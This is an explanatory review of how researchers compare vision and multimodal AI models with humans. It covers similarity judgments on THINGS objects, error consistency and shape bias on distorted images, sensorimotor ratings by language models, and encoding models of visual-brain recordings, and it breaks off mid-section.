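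Fitting starts from random weights and adjusts them to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Weights cannot be negative, so one dimension never cancels another. A penalty also pushes most weights to zero, on the assumption that a few properties are enough to describe most objects. One common version starts with 150 dimensions and drops those that apply to almost no objects. People then name the remaining dimensions by looking at the pictures with the highest weights on each. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists labels for the 66 THINGS dimensions, including "food-related", "weapon-related or danger-related", "tubular" and "red".

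### Reading an answer from a network

Researchers compute an image classifier's answer from its representations because the classifier can't answer the question directly. They take the network's list of numbers for each picture, calculate the similarity of each pair, and treat the picture outside the most similar pair as the odd one out. Muttenthaler and colleagues use cosine similarity, which treats the lists as vectors and compares their directions but not their lengths. For the network layer in the bicycle example, the cosine similarity is 1.00 for bicycle and unicycle, 0.05 for unicycle and giraffe, and 0.04 for bicycle and giraffe, so the answer is the giraffe.

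The score is the share of trios on which the model's answer matches the human one. Its noise ceiling is about 67 percent. Researchers call the score "zero-shot" when they have not fitted anything to the human choices. Alternatively, they can fit a linear probe, a linear transformation of the representation that makes the model's answers match human choices as closely as possible, and test it on pictures they did not use for the fit.

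### What mattered in the 2022 comparison

Muttenthaler and colleagues compared a wide range of image networks with an earlier release of the THINGS data, which contained 1.46 million answers from 5,301 people. They also used two smaller datasets, each from 20 people who arranged pictures on a screen so that similar ones lay close together.

Better classifiers were not more human-like, as ImageNet accuracy had a correlation of only 0.10 with zero-shot agreement. Parameter count made no visible difference, and networks with different architectures but the same training objective scored about the same. The objective mattered much more. With the architecture fixed as ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, different objectives gave substantially different scores. Among networks trained without labels, those that learned to tell different images apart agreed with people better than those that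 learned only to match altered copies of the same image, even though the second group classified ImageNet better.

Training data also mattered. With a linear probe, networks trained on captioned images or on a very large private Google collection came closest to people, reaching 60 to 61.5 percent, against 64 percent for an embedding fitted directly to human choices. Without the probe, their advantage was inconsistent. Results differed little across captioned collections of 400 million to 6.6 billion images, so Muttenthaler and colleagues doubted that more images alone would close the gap. The probe learned from THINGS also improved agreement on the two arrangement datasets, which suggests that it captured more than patterns specific to one task.

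Agreement also varied by concept. The networks represented food and animals well, and sports equipment and royal objects badly.

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues later found partly similar results with a different task. In *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, they compared 77 pretrained networks with people learning categories and numerical relationships from natural images. Training set size again mattered, and many of the networks that best predicted human choices had been trained on images and text together. The effect of model size varied by model type.

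### Why the best-fitting network may be the wrong one

Linear probes raise scores a great deal, and it is tempting to conclude that the network with the highest probed score has the most human-like representation. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested this inference with data whose true source they knew. Their procedure had five steps:

1. They fitted each of 20 vision networks to 4.5 million human choices from THINGS, using a linear transformation of its final representational layer.
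2. They adjusted the randomness of each fitted network's answers so that their consistency matched the human noise ceiling of 67.8 percent.
3. They chose one network as the source and drew synthetic answers from its probabilities.
4. They fitted all 20 networks, including the source, to the synthetic answers from scratch.
5. They checked which network best predicted synthetic answers about images that had played no part in the fit.

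If the method works, the source network should win. Avitan and Golan used each of the 20 networks as the source with 30 random samples, for a total of 600 simulations at each dataset size. Picking a winner at random would be right 5 percent of the time. With a few thousand trios, the source won less than 20 percent of the time. With 100,000 trios, which they describe as typical of small-scale experiments, it won less than half the time. Even with 4.2 million, it won less than 80 percent of the time.

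The mistakes were systematic. A ResNet-50 version of OpenAI's CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, often ranked first on data generated by another network. Adding ten more networks lowered the success rate to about 70 percent. The top-ranked network had the right type of training objective only 73.7 percent of the time, although identifying the type should be much easier than identifying the exact network.

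The flexibility of the fit explains much of this. If X holds the network's responses, with one row per image, the probe replaces X with XW and computes similarities as

S = XW(XW)ᵀ = XWWᵀXᵀ.

The matrix W can stretch, shrink and mix directions of the representation. For example, one network might separate images mainly by colour and only slightly by whether they show an animal, while another does the reverse. If people's choices depend on whether an image shows an animal, fitting W to those choices stretches the animal direction in the first network and shrinks the colour direction. The two networks then produce nearly the same similarities, even though their original representations differ.

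For a layer of 768 units, W has 589,824 adjustable numbers, which leaves a lot of room for such adjustment. If a layer has at least as many units as there are images, and its responses to them are linearly independent, a suitable W can reproduce any similarity table for those images exactly. A penalty on W and testing on new images limit this freedom, but evidently not enough.

The number of adjustable values does not fully explain why some sources were hard to identify. Avitan and Golan gave every network the same number by reducing all representations to 500 dimensions, but recovery did not improve. Sources were harder to identify when the original fit to human data had greatly changed their geometry, and when their fitted representations spread over many dimensions.

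Less flexible fits made the source easier to identify but predicted human choices much less accurately. With the full transformation, several networks came close to the noise ceiling, and none was significantly better than all the others. Avitan and Golan suggest choosing images on which the networks disagree, or constraining the transformation. Their test was also easier than a real study in one respect, because the true source was always among the candidates, whereas in a real study the source is the human mind, which is not a candidate.

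This affects some of the 2022 results more than others. The finding about training objectives does not depend on the probe, because it came from zero-shot scores and controlled comparisons. The advantage of large and captioned datasets was clearest with the probe, so the evidence that it reflects the representations themselves is weaker.

### Visual and semantic dimensions

A single score also does not show which properties two systems agree on. To identify these, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans*, treated a network like another participant. They computed 20 million odd-one-out choices for 24,102 photographs of the THINGS objects from the second-to-last layer of VGG-16, a 2014 image classifier common in neuroscience. They then used the same method to fit embeddings to these choices and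 to the 4.7 million human ones, which gave 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people.

Two experts rated each dimension as mainly visual, mainly semantic, mixed or unclear, without knowing whether it came from people or the network. A visual dimension might be "round" or "green", and a semantic one "food-related". Semantic dimensions clearly dominated in people, while the network had a much larger share of visual and mixed ones. Four other networks also had a visual bias. The bias was smaller in CLIP, which was trained on captions, but it was still present. The raters worked in the same laboratory, which might be a concern, but a separate analysis using a text embedding found a similar pattern.

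The human and network similarity tables matched moderately overall, with a correlation of 0.55. Some individual dimensions matched much better, up to 0.80, but even these could be misleading. One network dimension looked animal-related, and standard methods for visualising what drives a dimension supported such labels. But a direct comparison with the human version showed that the network dimension gave low values to some pictures of animals and high values to some cages and mesh.

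Mahner and colleagues also removed dimensions one at a time to see which ones determined each choice. In a sizable fraction of trios, the network and people gave the same answer but relied on different dimensions. High agreement on this task is therefore weak evidence that a model groups things for the same reasons people do.

Deliberate similarity judgments may exaggerate how semantic human vision is. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that people, like the network, may recognise objects by a largely visual strategy. If so, the network would be a better model of recognition than of the concepts people use when they compare things.

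*Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) extends the same approach beyond odd-one-out data. Its method recovers dimensions from any table of non-negative similarities, including one computed from brain recordings. In simulations, the method detected the properties that shaped a table at noise levels where RSA often missed them, because RSA tests each property against a table that many other properties also shape.

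### Eight categories instead of a thousand

If networks rely too much on visual detail, the usual training task may be partly responsible, because telling apart 1,000 ImageNet categories requires fine distinctions, such as between dog breeds. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* tests what happens with far fewer categories. The researchers found the three directions along which CLIP's representations of the ImageNet photographs varied most, then split the images at the median along each direction to get eight broad classes. They trained a small network from scratch to predict only these classes.

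The resulting network matched human similarity judgments better than an identical network trained on the 1,000 categories, and this held for 82 percent of the THINGS objects. It also scored higher than every pretrained model in the comparison, including CLIP itself, although the researchers did not test those differences for statistical significance. The scores came from RSA with no transformation fitted to the human data, so they avoid the problem with linear probes. The researchers chose the layer using one set of objects and measured the score on another, so searching for the best layer did not inflate the score.

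Because the labels came from CLIP, the new network could have picked up some of CLIP's knowledge through them. To check this, the researchers made eight classes by hand from three distinctions: natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. Training on these classes also matched human similarity judgments better than training on the 1,000 categories, though slightly less well than training on the CLIP classes. Classes based on raw pixel values worked poorly, so coarse labels alone were not enough. A network trained on only 10,000 images with CLIP-derived classes still beat the 1,000-category network trained on about a million.

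These results support the earlier finding that the training objective matters, but they may also reflect the human benchmark's emphasis on broad categories. Most pairs of THINGS objects come from different broad groups, such as an animal and a vehicle, so a network that separates those groups cleanly will score well overall, even if it doesn't judge similarities among animals as people would. People also recognise thousands of specific things, and the paper acknowledges that this must require learning more than a handful of broad distinctions.

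### Object concepts in multimodal language models

Researchers can put the odd-one-out question to a language model directly. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) did this with the THINGS objects in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*. According to the summary in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), they analysed 4.7 million judgments from people, ChatGPT-3.5 (text only) and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 (text and images). They fitted a 66-dimensional embedding to each source's judgments.

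The models' dimensions were easy to interpret. Some were semantic, such as "animal-related", and others were perceptual, such as "fine-grained pattern". Both models' embeddings aligned strongly with the human embedding. They also matched activity in brain regions that respond selectively to certain categories, including the fusiform face area and the parahippocampal place area, which responds strongly to scenes. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua (2025) reported that multimodal models' choices were more consistent with people's than those of text-only models.

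Du and colleagues inferred these embeddings from the models' answers, whereas Mahner and colleagues computed VGG-16's choices from its internal activity. Du and colleagues' result therefore shows that a compact set of dimensions predicts the models' answers, but not that any layer organises objects along those dimensions. Language models also learn from text containing many human statements about which things are alike, so their agreement with people on common objects is less surprising than it would be for a network trained on images alone.

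### What text-only models miss

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested how much models learn about the many properties of common objects that people seldom write down. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini to rate about 4,442 words, using the same instructions that people had received in two large surveys. Seven of the 18 scales did not ask about particular senses or actions, for example how pleasant or concrete a word is. Six asked how strongly people experience the thing through a sense such as smell or touch, and five asked about actions with a part of the body such as the hand or the torso.

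People differ in their ratings, so the researchers compared each model's correlation with individual people to the correlation between one person and another. They counted how often the model was not detectably worse:

| Type of scale | Comparisons at human level | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Sensory | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Motor | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

All the sensory and motor successes came from GPT-4. When Xu and colleagues applied RSA to the ratings, the match was again closest on the non-sensorimotor scales. This pattern remained when they controlled for how concrete the words were.

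GPT-4 and Gemini had learned from images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM had not. GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 was largest on scales closely related to vision, and the strength of a scale's relation to vision accounted for about 70 percent of the variation in that advantage. It accounted for 26 percent of the variation in Gemini's advantage over PaLM. This suggests that learning from images may have helped, but the models in each pair differ in many other ways, and their developers have published little about the training. Xu and colleagues suggest that the motor results were especially weak because people may seldom describe movements in text, or because motor knowledge may depend more on having a body.

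Training a model on images does not guarantee that its visual ratings will resemble people's. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) found that visual ratings from GPT-4o-mini, which accepts images, had a correlation of −0.08 with people's. The model's overall match with human sensorimotor ratings was 0.19, and further training on human ratings raised it to 0.72. The gain was much smaller when the extra training used a question-and-answer format, so the improvement may partly reflect learning how to do the rating task.

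The form of the question also matters for abstract words. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two experiments in which people list the properties of a concept, using 21 language models. People tend to list sensory, social and emotional properties for abstract nouns, and the models' lists differed from human ones in this respect by a large and consistent margin. Yet the researchers found features related to these kinds of experience in the internal activity of Google's Gemma models. Some of the relevant structure can therefore be present in a model without appearing in its answers.

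### How context changes similarity

People's similarity judgments change with what else is in view, but all of these comparisons assume that two things have one fixed similarity. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model without context treats the dog as the odd one out, because the canoe and the cart are both vehicles. When a picture of a deer is shown with them, people choose the canoe as the odd one out, because the dog and the cart both involve animals.

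Born and colleagues used data from an experiment in which people saw a central picture surrounded by eight others and chose the two most similar to it. They turned each answer into odd-one-out trios, with the central picture as context. Ordinary models compute the similarity of two images from their representations x and y alone. Born and colleagues instead computed

s = xᵀA(c)y,

where the matrix A(c) depends on the context picture c. The matrix strengthens some directions of the representation and weakens others, so a deer can increase the importance of animals. This improved accuracy by up to 15 percent over a version without context, and it helped with all six sets of representations they tried.

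THINGS includes context only in a limited form, through the third object's effect on how people compare the other two. The fitted embedding averages over many third objects, so a network could match these averages well and still fail to shift as people do when the situation changes. Born and colleagues report an improvement, but their added component learned to adjust to context from human choices, so the result does not show that the original networks already adjust as people do.

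## Whether humans and models make the same mistakes on unfamiliar images

Similarity judgments show how people group objects they recognise easily. Mistakes on difficult pictures give evidence about which features a person or a network uses to recognise an object.

Accuracy alone does not show whether humans and models make the same mistakes, because two equally accurate systems can misclassify different images. They can also differ in the abilities they use to reach that accuracy. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues compared vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information from all of them. Two of these had the same basic design and nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, 76 and 75 percent, but on a test that depends on how an object's parts are arranged, the first scored 24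 percent and the second 78 percent.

### Calculating error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed error consistency as a way to compare mistakes picture by picture. It applies Cohen's kappa (κ), a statistic that social scientists use to measure agreement between raters. The first step is to mark every answer as right or wrong, ignoring which wrong answer it was. If two observers have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right on a share p₁p₂ of the pictures and both wrong on a share (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Their expected agreement is therefore

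c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Error consistency compares this with the agreement actually observed, c_obs:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

κ is 0 when the observers agree no more often than chance predicts, and 1 when they get exactly the same pictures right and wrong. A negative κ means they tend to miss different pictures.

Suppose a person and a network see the same 200 pictures. The person gets 160 right (80 percent) and the network gets 150 right (75 percent). If their mistakes were unrelated, we would expect both to be right on 120 pictures and both to be wrong on 10, so c_exp is 130/200, or 0.65. If both are actually right on 127 and both wrong on 17, c_obs is 144/200, or 0.72, and κ is 0.07/0.35, or 0.20.

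In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) interpret κ using a model in which one observer copies the other's result, right or wrong, on some of the pictures and answers the rest independently. If the two are equally accurate, κ is the share of pictures copied. For example, κ would be 0.20 if one observer copied the other's result on a fifth of the pictures.

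### The first comparisons

The 2020 study used answers from ten people in a laboratory, who saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories. The pictures were 160 line drawings, 160 silhouettes and 1,280 cue-conflict images. A cue-conflict image shows one object with the texture of another, such as a bottle with a bear's texture, and the correct answer is the category that matches the shape. Geirhos and colleagues compared these people with 16 standard image classifiers and with CORnet-S, a recurrent network that its developers had called the best current model of the primate visual stream.

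On cue-conflict images, κ averaged 0.331 between pairs of people. It was 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, and 0.066 between people and CORnet-S. AlexNet, a much less accurate network from 2012, scored slightly higher with people, at 0.080. Between CORnet-S and ResNet-50, κ was 0.711. On all three sets of images, networks were more consistent with other networks than people were with other people.

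Much of the difference between 0.331 and 0.068 follows from accuracy. Two observers with accuracies p₁ and p₂ cannot agree on more than 1 − |p₁ − p₂| of the pictures. People named the shape in about 78 percent of the cue-conflict images and ResNet-50 in 18 percent, which limits κ to about 0.12. ResNet-50 therefore reached more than half of the highest κ it could have reached. People and ResNet-50 clearly treat these images differently, but κ adds little to what the accuracies already show.

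Silhouettes make a fairer test because people and networks were closer in accuracy. People scored 75 percent and the average network 54 percent, which allows a κ of up to about 0.56. Networks that did better on ImageNet also made more human-like mistakes on silhouettes, but not on line drawings or cue-conflict images.

### Shape and texture

Cue-conflict images also give a simpler measure, shape bias. Researchers discard every answer that matches neither the shape nor the texture, then calculate the share of the rest that match the shape. If a network names the shape in 200 images, the texture in 600 and something else in 480, its shape bias is 25 percent. People average 96 percent, and a standard ResNet-50 scores 21 percent.

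Training on images with altered textures can greatly increase shape bias. Among the networks that Geirhos and colleagues compared, shape bias ranged from 21 to 81 percent, and κ with people on cue-conflict images rose with it, from 0.07 to 0.20. Some of that rise is automatic because the shape counts as the correct answer. A network that classifies images by shape more often comes closer to human accuracy, which raises the maximum possible κ.

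A high shape bias is also weaker evidence of human-like vision than it seems. Doshi and colleagues point out that the score rises if a network gets better at using shape or just gets worse at using texture. To separate the two, they used an image generator to make pairs of pictures from the same 16 square pieces, arranged, for example, as a wolf in one picture and an elephant in the other. A network passes only if it recognises both. With nine categories, guessing succeeds about once in 81 tries.

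Of the 86 networks tested, the best came close to human performance. Three methods known to increase shape bias (training on altered textures, training on images designed to fool the network, and silencing all but the most active units) had little or no effect on the new score. Networks that can only combine information within small areas of an image scored near chance, so the edges where pieces meet are not enough to identify the answer. The new score also predicted how well a network handles noisy images better than shape bias did, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.62 respectively.

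People are sensitive to texture too. In *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (2026), de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues found that vision transformers are better than a convolutional network at predicting how well people recognise textures. Convolutional networks, an older design that includes ResNet-50, build their representations by sliding small filters across the image.

### The model-vs-human benchmark

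In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues extended the comparison to the 17 picture sets described in the first section, which now form the model-vs-human benchmark. Human answers already existed for 12 of them, but different people had seen different pictures, so nobody could compare their mistakes on the same picture. The researchers repeated those experiments, showing every observer the same pictures. They calculate a network's overall κ by averaging over people, then over the strengths of each distortion, and finally over the 17 sets.

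Accuracy improved much faster than error consistency (κ). People average 72 percent correct on the benchmark, and κ between them averages 0.43. ResNet-50 gets 56 percent and a κ of 0.21. *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) lists results for the 52 networks in the original comparison, two of which were more accurate than people. Noisy Student, trained on 300 million images, reached 83 percent with a κ of 0.17, and a large vision transformer reached 73 percent with a κ of 0.21. Neither κ was higher than ResNet-50's. CLIP's mistakes were closest to people's, with a κ of 0.28 at 71 percent accuracy.

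### How precise the scores are

The benchmark's κ values originally came without confidence intervals. Klein and colleagues calculate these intervals by resampling. They draw pictures at random from the original set, allowing repeats, until they have as many as the set contains, then recompute κ. They repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95 percent of the results as the interval.

The intervals are wide. In the example with 200 pictures and a κ of 0.20, a standard approximation gives a range of about 0.05 to 0.35, which 1,000 pictures would narrow to about 0.13 to 0.27. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer, but single conditions in the benchmark have only 160 to 640 pictures and usually four to six people. Averaging over many conditions makes the overall score more stable.

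When Klein and colleagues reanalysed the benchmark, people were still clearly more consistent with each other than any network was with people, but every network's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. Neighbouring networks' intervals also overlapped on Brain-Score, which uses these data as one of its tests. CLIP was first, but any of the top ten networks could have been second. Klein and colleagues estimated the Brain-Score intervals by simulation because the platform had not stored the networks' individual answers.

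More trials do not correct for unequal accuracy. A network that is right 95 percent of the time cannot have a κ above 0.24 with a person who is right 72 percent of the time, even if the person also missed every picture the network missed. If the network makes no mistakes, κ is 0. Networks that are more accurate than people will therefore score lower, whatever the reason for their few remaining mistakes. Klein and colleagues advise choosing pictures on which accuracy is around 75 percent and never above 90.

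Jaini and colleagues tested three versions of ViT-22B, a Google vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, and κ was higher for the less accurate versions. The version with 84 percent accuracy had a κ of 0.20, the one with 80 percent had 0.26, and the one with 64 percent had 0.28.

### Larger models, image generators and blur

ViT-22B's shape bias of 87 percent was far above that of earlier classifiers, but its mistakes were no more human-like than CLIP's. The next improvement came from models that generate images. Jaini and colleagues turned three of them into classifiers, including Google's Imagen. To classify a picture, they add noise to it and have Imagen reconstruct it 16 times, using a prompt that names a different category each time, such as "a bad photo of a dog". They choose the category whose reconstruction is closest to the original picture. They repeat this with different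 amounts of noise and combine the results.

Imagen had a shape bias of 99 percent and a κ of 0.31, the highest at the time. The other two generators also had shape biases above 90 percent, but their κ values were only 0.26 and 0.23. Jaini and colleagues suspected that learning to remove noise from images makes a model attend to overall shape more than fine texture. They tested this by training and evaluating a ResNet-50 on noisy images. Its shape bias rose from 21 to 78 percent, but its κ fell from 0.21 to 0.18, so a large gain in shape bias does not always make a network's mistakes more like those of humans.

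Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, found a simpler explanation for Imagen's score. The version of Imagen in these tests shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. They tested a large open version of CLIP without retraining it. Shrinking the pictures in the same way raised its κ from 0.28 to 0.35, above Imagen's. Slightly blurring the pictures raised it to 0.37, which halved the remaining gap to people.

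| Observer | Accuracy | κ with people | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 0.43 | 96% |
| ResNet-50 | 56% | 0.21 | 21% |
| CLIP | 71% | 0.28 | 57% |
| ViT-22B | 80% | 0.26 | 87% |
| Imagen | 71% | 0.31 | 99% |
| Large open CLIP | 78% | 0.28 | 60% |
| Large open CLIP, blurred pictures | 72% | 0.37 | 96% |

Wolff and colleagues think blur helps because people also miss some of the detail in a picture, particularly when it appears for only a fifth of a second. A filter based on 1979 measurements of how much contrast people need to see coarse and fine patterns gave a κ of 0.365, nearly the same as the best blur. This is the most convincing part of the evidence, because nobody had adjusted the filter to fit the mistakes in the benchmark, whereas Wolff and colleagues chose the best amount of blur by its benchmark score. They also trained a filter that reached 0.38, but they tested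 it on the same pictures, so that figure is probably somewhat too high.

Blurring also lowered the network's accuracy to the human average, which by itself leaves more room for agreement. Lower accuracy is not sufficient, however, since removing coarse information and keeping fine detail reduced accuracy drastically but gave low κ values. The results show that a network can do better than Imagen without learning to generate images, but they do not rule out some benefit from it.

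The score of 0.37 is still well below the maximum of 0.674. Wolff and colleagues calculated this maximum as the κ that the best possible set of right and wrong answers would have with the people in the benchmark, at an accuracy of 67 percent. It is higher than the κ of 0.43 between people because everyone makes some mistakes that others do not. A model that missed only the pictures most people miss would agree with each person better than people agree with each other.

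### Sorting distortions by human difficulty

An overall κ combines mild distortions with severe ones. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu and colleagues separate them by how difficult people find them. They first convert each accuracy a to its logit, ln(a/(1 − a)), which spreads out values close to 100 percent. A distortion's score is then

Δ = (mean logit with the distortion − mean logit without it) / s,

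where s is the standard deviation of the logits for undistorted pictures. Those logits average 2.14, equivalent to an accuracy of about 89 percent, and s is 0.28. A distortion that reduces accuracy to 50 percent, where the logit is 0, therefore scores −7.6.

This puts very different distortions on one scale. For example, a certain level of blur is about as hard for people as a certain level of filtering that leaves only fine detail. A clustering method divided the conditions into four groups: almost undistorted, near, far and extreme. The extreme group consisted of the conditions in which people did no better than chance, and Xu and colleagues left it out of the comparison with networks.

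They also added a second measure, misclassification agreement. This is how often two observers chose the same wrong category for the pictures they both got wrong, again corrected for chance. They averaged this with κ and divided the result by the corresponding figure for pairs of people.

The ranking of 31 networks by similarity to people depended on how distorted the images were. With milder distortions, convolutional networks and models trained on images with text, such as CLIP, were more human-like than vision transformers trained on images alone, even though the transformers were often more accurate. With severe distortions, the transformers were about as human-like as the image-and-text models, and the convolutional networks were less so. Under heavy blur or noise, κ between convolutional networks and people was close to zero. No network agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed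 with each other, whether the distortions were mild or severe.

The ranking is weaker evidence of why some models did better. The image-and-text models learned from far more pictures than the convolutional networks, so their advantage may have little to do with language. The vision transformer group also included EfficientNet, a convolutional network. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Wolff and colleagues tested the large multimodal models behind current chat assistants, so their results describe the best image classifiers of a few years ago more than the most capable AI systems of 2026.

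### What shared mistakes can show

A high κ on unfamiliar images is evidence that a network fails to recognise objects in the same images that people do. People who rely on the network can better anticipate its failures when those failures resemble their own. A high κ is also stronger evidence of human-like generalization than high accuracy, which a network can achieve with features that people do not use.

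Some agreement in mistakes comes from the pictures themselves. Almost any observer is likely to miss an object that is small or partly hidden. Xu and colleagues think this explains why people agree so well under mild distortions, which mainly affect pictures that were already ambiguous. Under severe distortions, mistakes vary more from person to person.

Error consistency also ignores what the wrong answers were. Xu and colleagues found that people shown pictures with very low contrast agreed closely about which ones they could recognise, but hardly at all on the wrong categories they chose for the others. A network could therefore fail on the same images as people but give different wrong answers. The benchmark also asks only for one of 16 everyday categories, so even a perfect score would not show that a network generalises other concepts as people do.

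The effect of blur is another reason for caution, because it raised κ by 0.09 without changing what the network had learned. Some of the earlier gap therefore reflected a difference in how much detail reached the network and the people, rather than in their concepts of a dog or a chair.

Even identical mistakes would not show that two systems work in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues compare this to two sorting algorithms, Quicksort and Mergesort, which always give the same output but reach it by different steps. To learn about the steps, researchers have to interfere with them, as Doshi and colleagues did with a vision transformer that was good at recognising their rearranged pictures. Its score dropped sharply when they let each patch use information only from nearby patches, mainly in the middle layers, but hardly changed when they allowed only information from distant patches. The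 network therefore recognises these objects by combining widely separated parts, but its success on the test could not have shown whether people do the same.

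## Predicting the visual brain from image models

Mistakes show where recognition fails, but not the stages of processing that lead to an answer. Brain recordings give evidence about those stages. To compare the recordings with a network, researchers most often fit a separate encoding model for each voxel or electrode, which predicts its response from the activity of one network layer.

### The encoding-model procedure

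Researchers show the same images to the network and to people or monkeys. For one voxel, they look for a weight for each unit in the layer, so that the weighted sum of the units' activity comes as close as possible to the voxel's response. A layer may have thousands of units when the study has only a thousand images. Ordinary regression could then fit the responses perfectly, noise included, and predict new images badly. Ridge regression limits this by penalising large weights. It chooses the weights w that minimise

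‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖²,

where y holds the voxel's responses, X holds the layer's activity with one row per image, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, tried 19 values of λ between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁹ and kept the one that best predicted responses to video clips left out of the fit.

Here is an example with a layer of two units, four images for fitting and four for testing. The numbers are invented and given relative to their averages.

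| Image | Use | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Voxel | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Fitting | 1 | 1 | 4 | |
| Cup | Fitting | 1 | −1 | 0 | |
| Tree | Fitting | −1 | 1 | −1 | |
| Car | Fitting | −1 | −1 | −3 | |
| Cat | Testing | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4.0 |
| Hat | Testing | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1.6 |
| Boat | Testing | 0 | −1 | −4 | −1.2 |
| Lamp | Testing | −2 | −1 | −1 | −4.4 |

Ordinary regression on the first four images gives weights of 2 and 1.5. With λ = 1, ridge regression shrinks them to 1.6 and 1.2, so the prediction for the cat is 1.6 × 1 + 1.2 × 2 = 4.0. Across the four test images, the predictions correlate at 0.64 with the voxel's responses.

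The last step is to divide by the noise ceiling. If repeated viewings suggest that no model could reach a correlation above 0.80, a correlation of 0.64 becomes a score of 0.64/0.80, or 0.80. Some studies first square both numbers to express them as shares of variation, which gives 0.41/0.64, or 0.64. Höfling and colleagues use the coefficient of determination, which also penalizes predictions that are too large or too small. In this example, it is only 0.15 before any division by a ceiling. Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare even when the procedures are nearly the same.

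Researchers repeat the fit for every voxel or electrode in a region, summarise the results with a mean or median, and average over individuals. They also have to choose which layer of the network to predict from. Höfling and colleagues considered at most 15 layers per network, picked the one that scored best on the training videos, and reported its score on separate test videos.

### Brain-Score

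Martin Schrimpf and colleagues introduced Brain-Score in 2018 to run such comparisons for many networks on the same data. Its vision benchmarks include tests of how well a network predicts recordings from four areas along the ventral stream, the pathway most closely associated with object recognition. These are V1, where visual signals first reach the cortex, followed by V2, V4 and IT. The platform combines the results for these areas into a neural score and the results from tests of human-like behaviour into a behavioural score. It also averages across benchmarks to give an overall vision score.

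*Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment* (Malhotra and Bowers, 2024) describes four IT datasets on the platform. In two, macaques saw objects from eight categories in random poses on random backgrounds. The backgrounds were meant to ensure that a network could predict the responses only by recognising the object despite its surroundings. The other two datasets used more natural images.

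### Different networks, similar scores

If the score measured how closely a network works like the brain, we would expect very different networks to get different scores. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well* (Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2021) tested this using nine image classifiers with 8 to 201 layers and 1.2 million to 138 million parameters. The brain data were fMRI recordings of IT from 24 people who saw 62 pictures of faces, bodies, objects and places.

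They used a version of RSA with a fitting step, which serves the same purpose as the regression weights in an encoding model. They reduced each layer to 100 dimensions, made a dissimilarity table for each dimension, and found the weighted combination of tables that best matched the human one. They then tested this combination on pictures and people left out of the fitting.

On average, networks with random weights explained 12 percent of the explainable variation. Training on object recognition alone raised this to about 20 percent, and fitting the untrained networks had about the same effect. Training and fitting together raised it to 48 percent. Before fitting, 8 of the 36 pairs of trained networks differed by more than people differ from one another, but no pair did after fitting.

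Noise explains some of this agreement. Only about 16 percent of the total variation was explainable, so the fitted networks accounted for about 8 percent of the total. Data this noisy could easily hide real differences between networks.

Fitting also produced the familiar match between early layers and early visual areas. Before fitting, the best-matching layer was a little over halfway through the network for both V1 and IT. After fitting, it was 48 percent of the way through for V1 and 70 percent for IT.

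*A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation* (Conwell, Prince and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar conclusion with 224 models. Many of them predicted brain activity about equally well even though their representations clearly differed. The paper suggests that the standard methods for linking models to brains may be too flexible, which was also the problem with linear probes of similarity judgments.

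A less sceptical explanation is that the brain shares what the networks have in common. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* examined more than 200,000 dimensions from networks with varied designs. The dimensions that best matched human fMRI data were those that many networks shared, and keeping fewer than ten of these from each network preserved most of that network's similarity to the brain. Some shared dimensions encoded simple image statistics, and others encoded the meaning of what was pictured.

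Both explanations may be partly right, and they limit the conclusions in the same way. A network's design amounts to a theory of how vision works, such as how many processing steps it needs. When networks with conflicting designs predict the brain equally well, their accuracy gives no reason to prefer one theory over another, though it may still support what the designs share. Storrs and colleagues point to deep hierarchies of filters that each respond to a small part of the image, which all nine of their networks had. But Höfling and colleagues found that vision transformers, which are not built this way, were among the best predictors of brain responses to video.

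### Predictions from backgrounds

A model that predicts brain responses very accurately may rely on features that merely correlate with the ones the brain uses. The pixel experiments described earlier were designed to produce this effect. Malhotra and Bowers looked for it in one of Brain-Score's datasets, which contains responses to 3,200 pictures of 64 objects.

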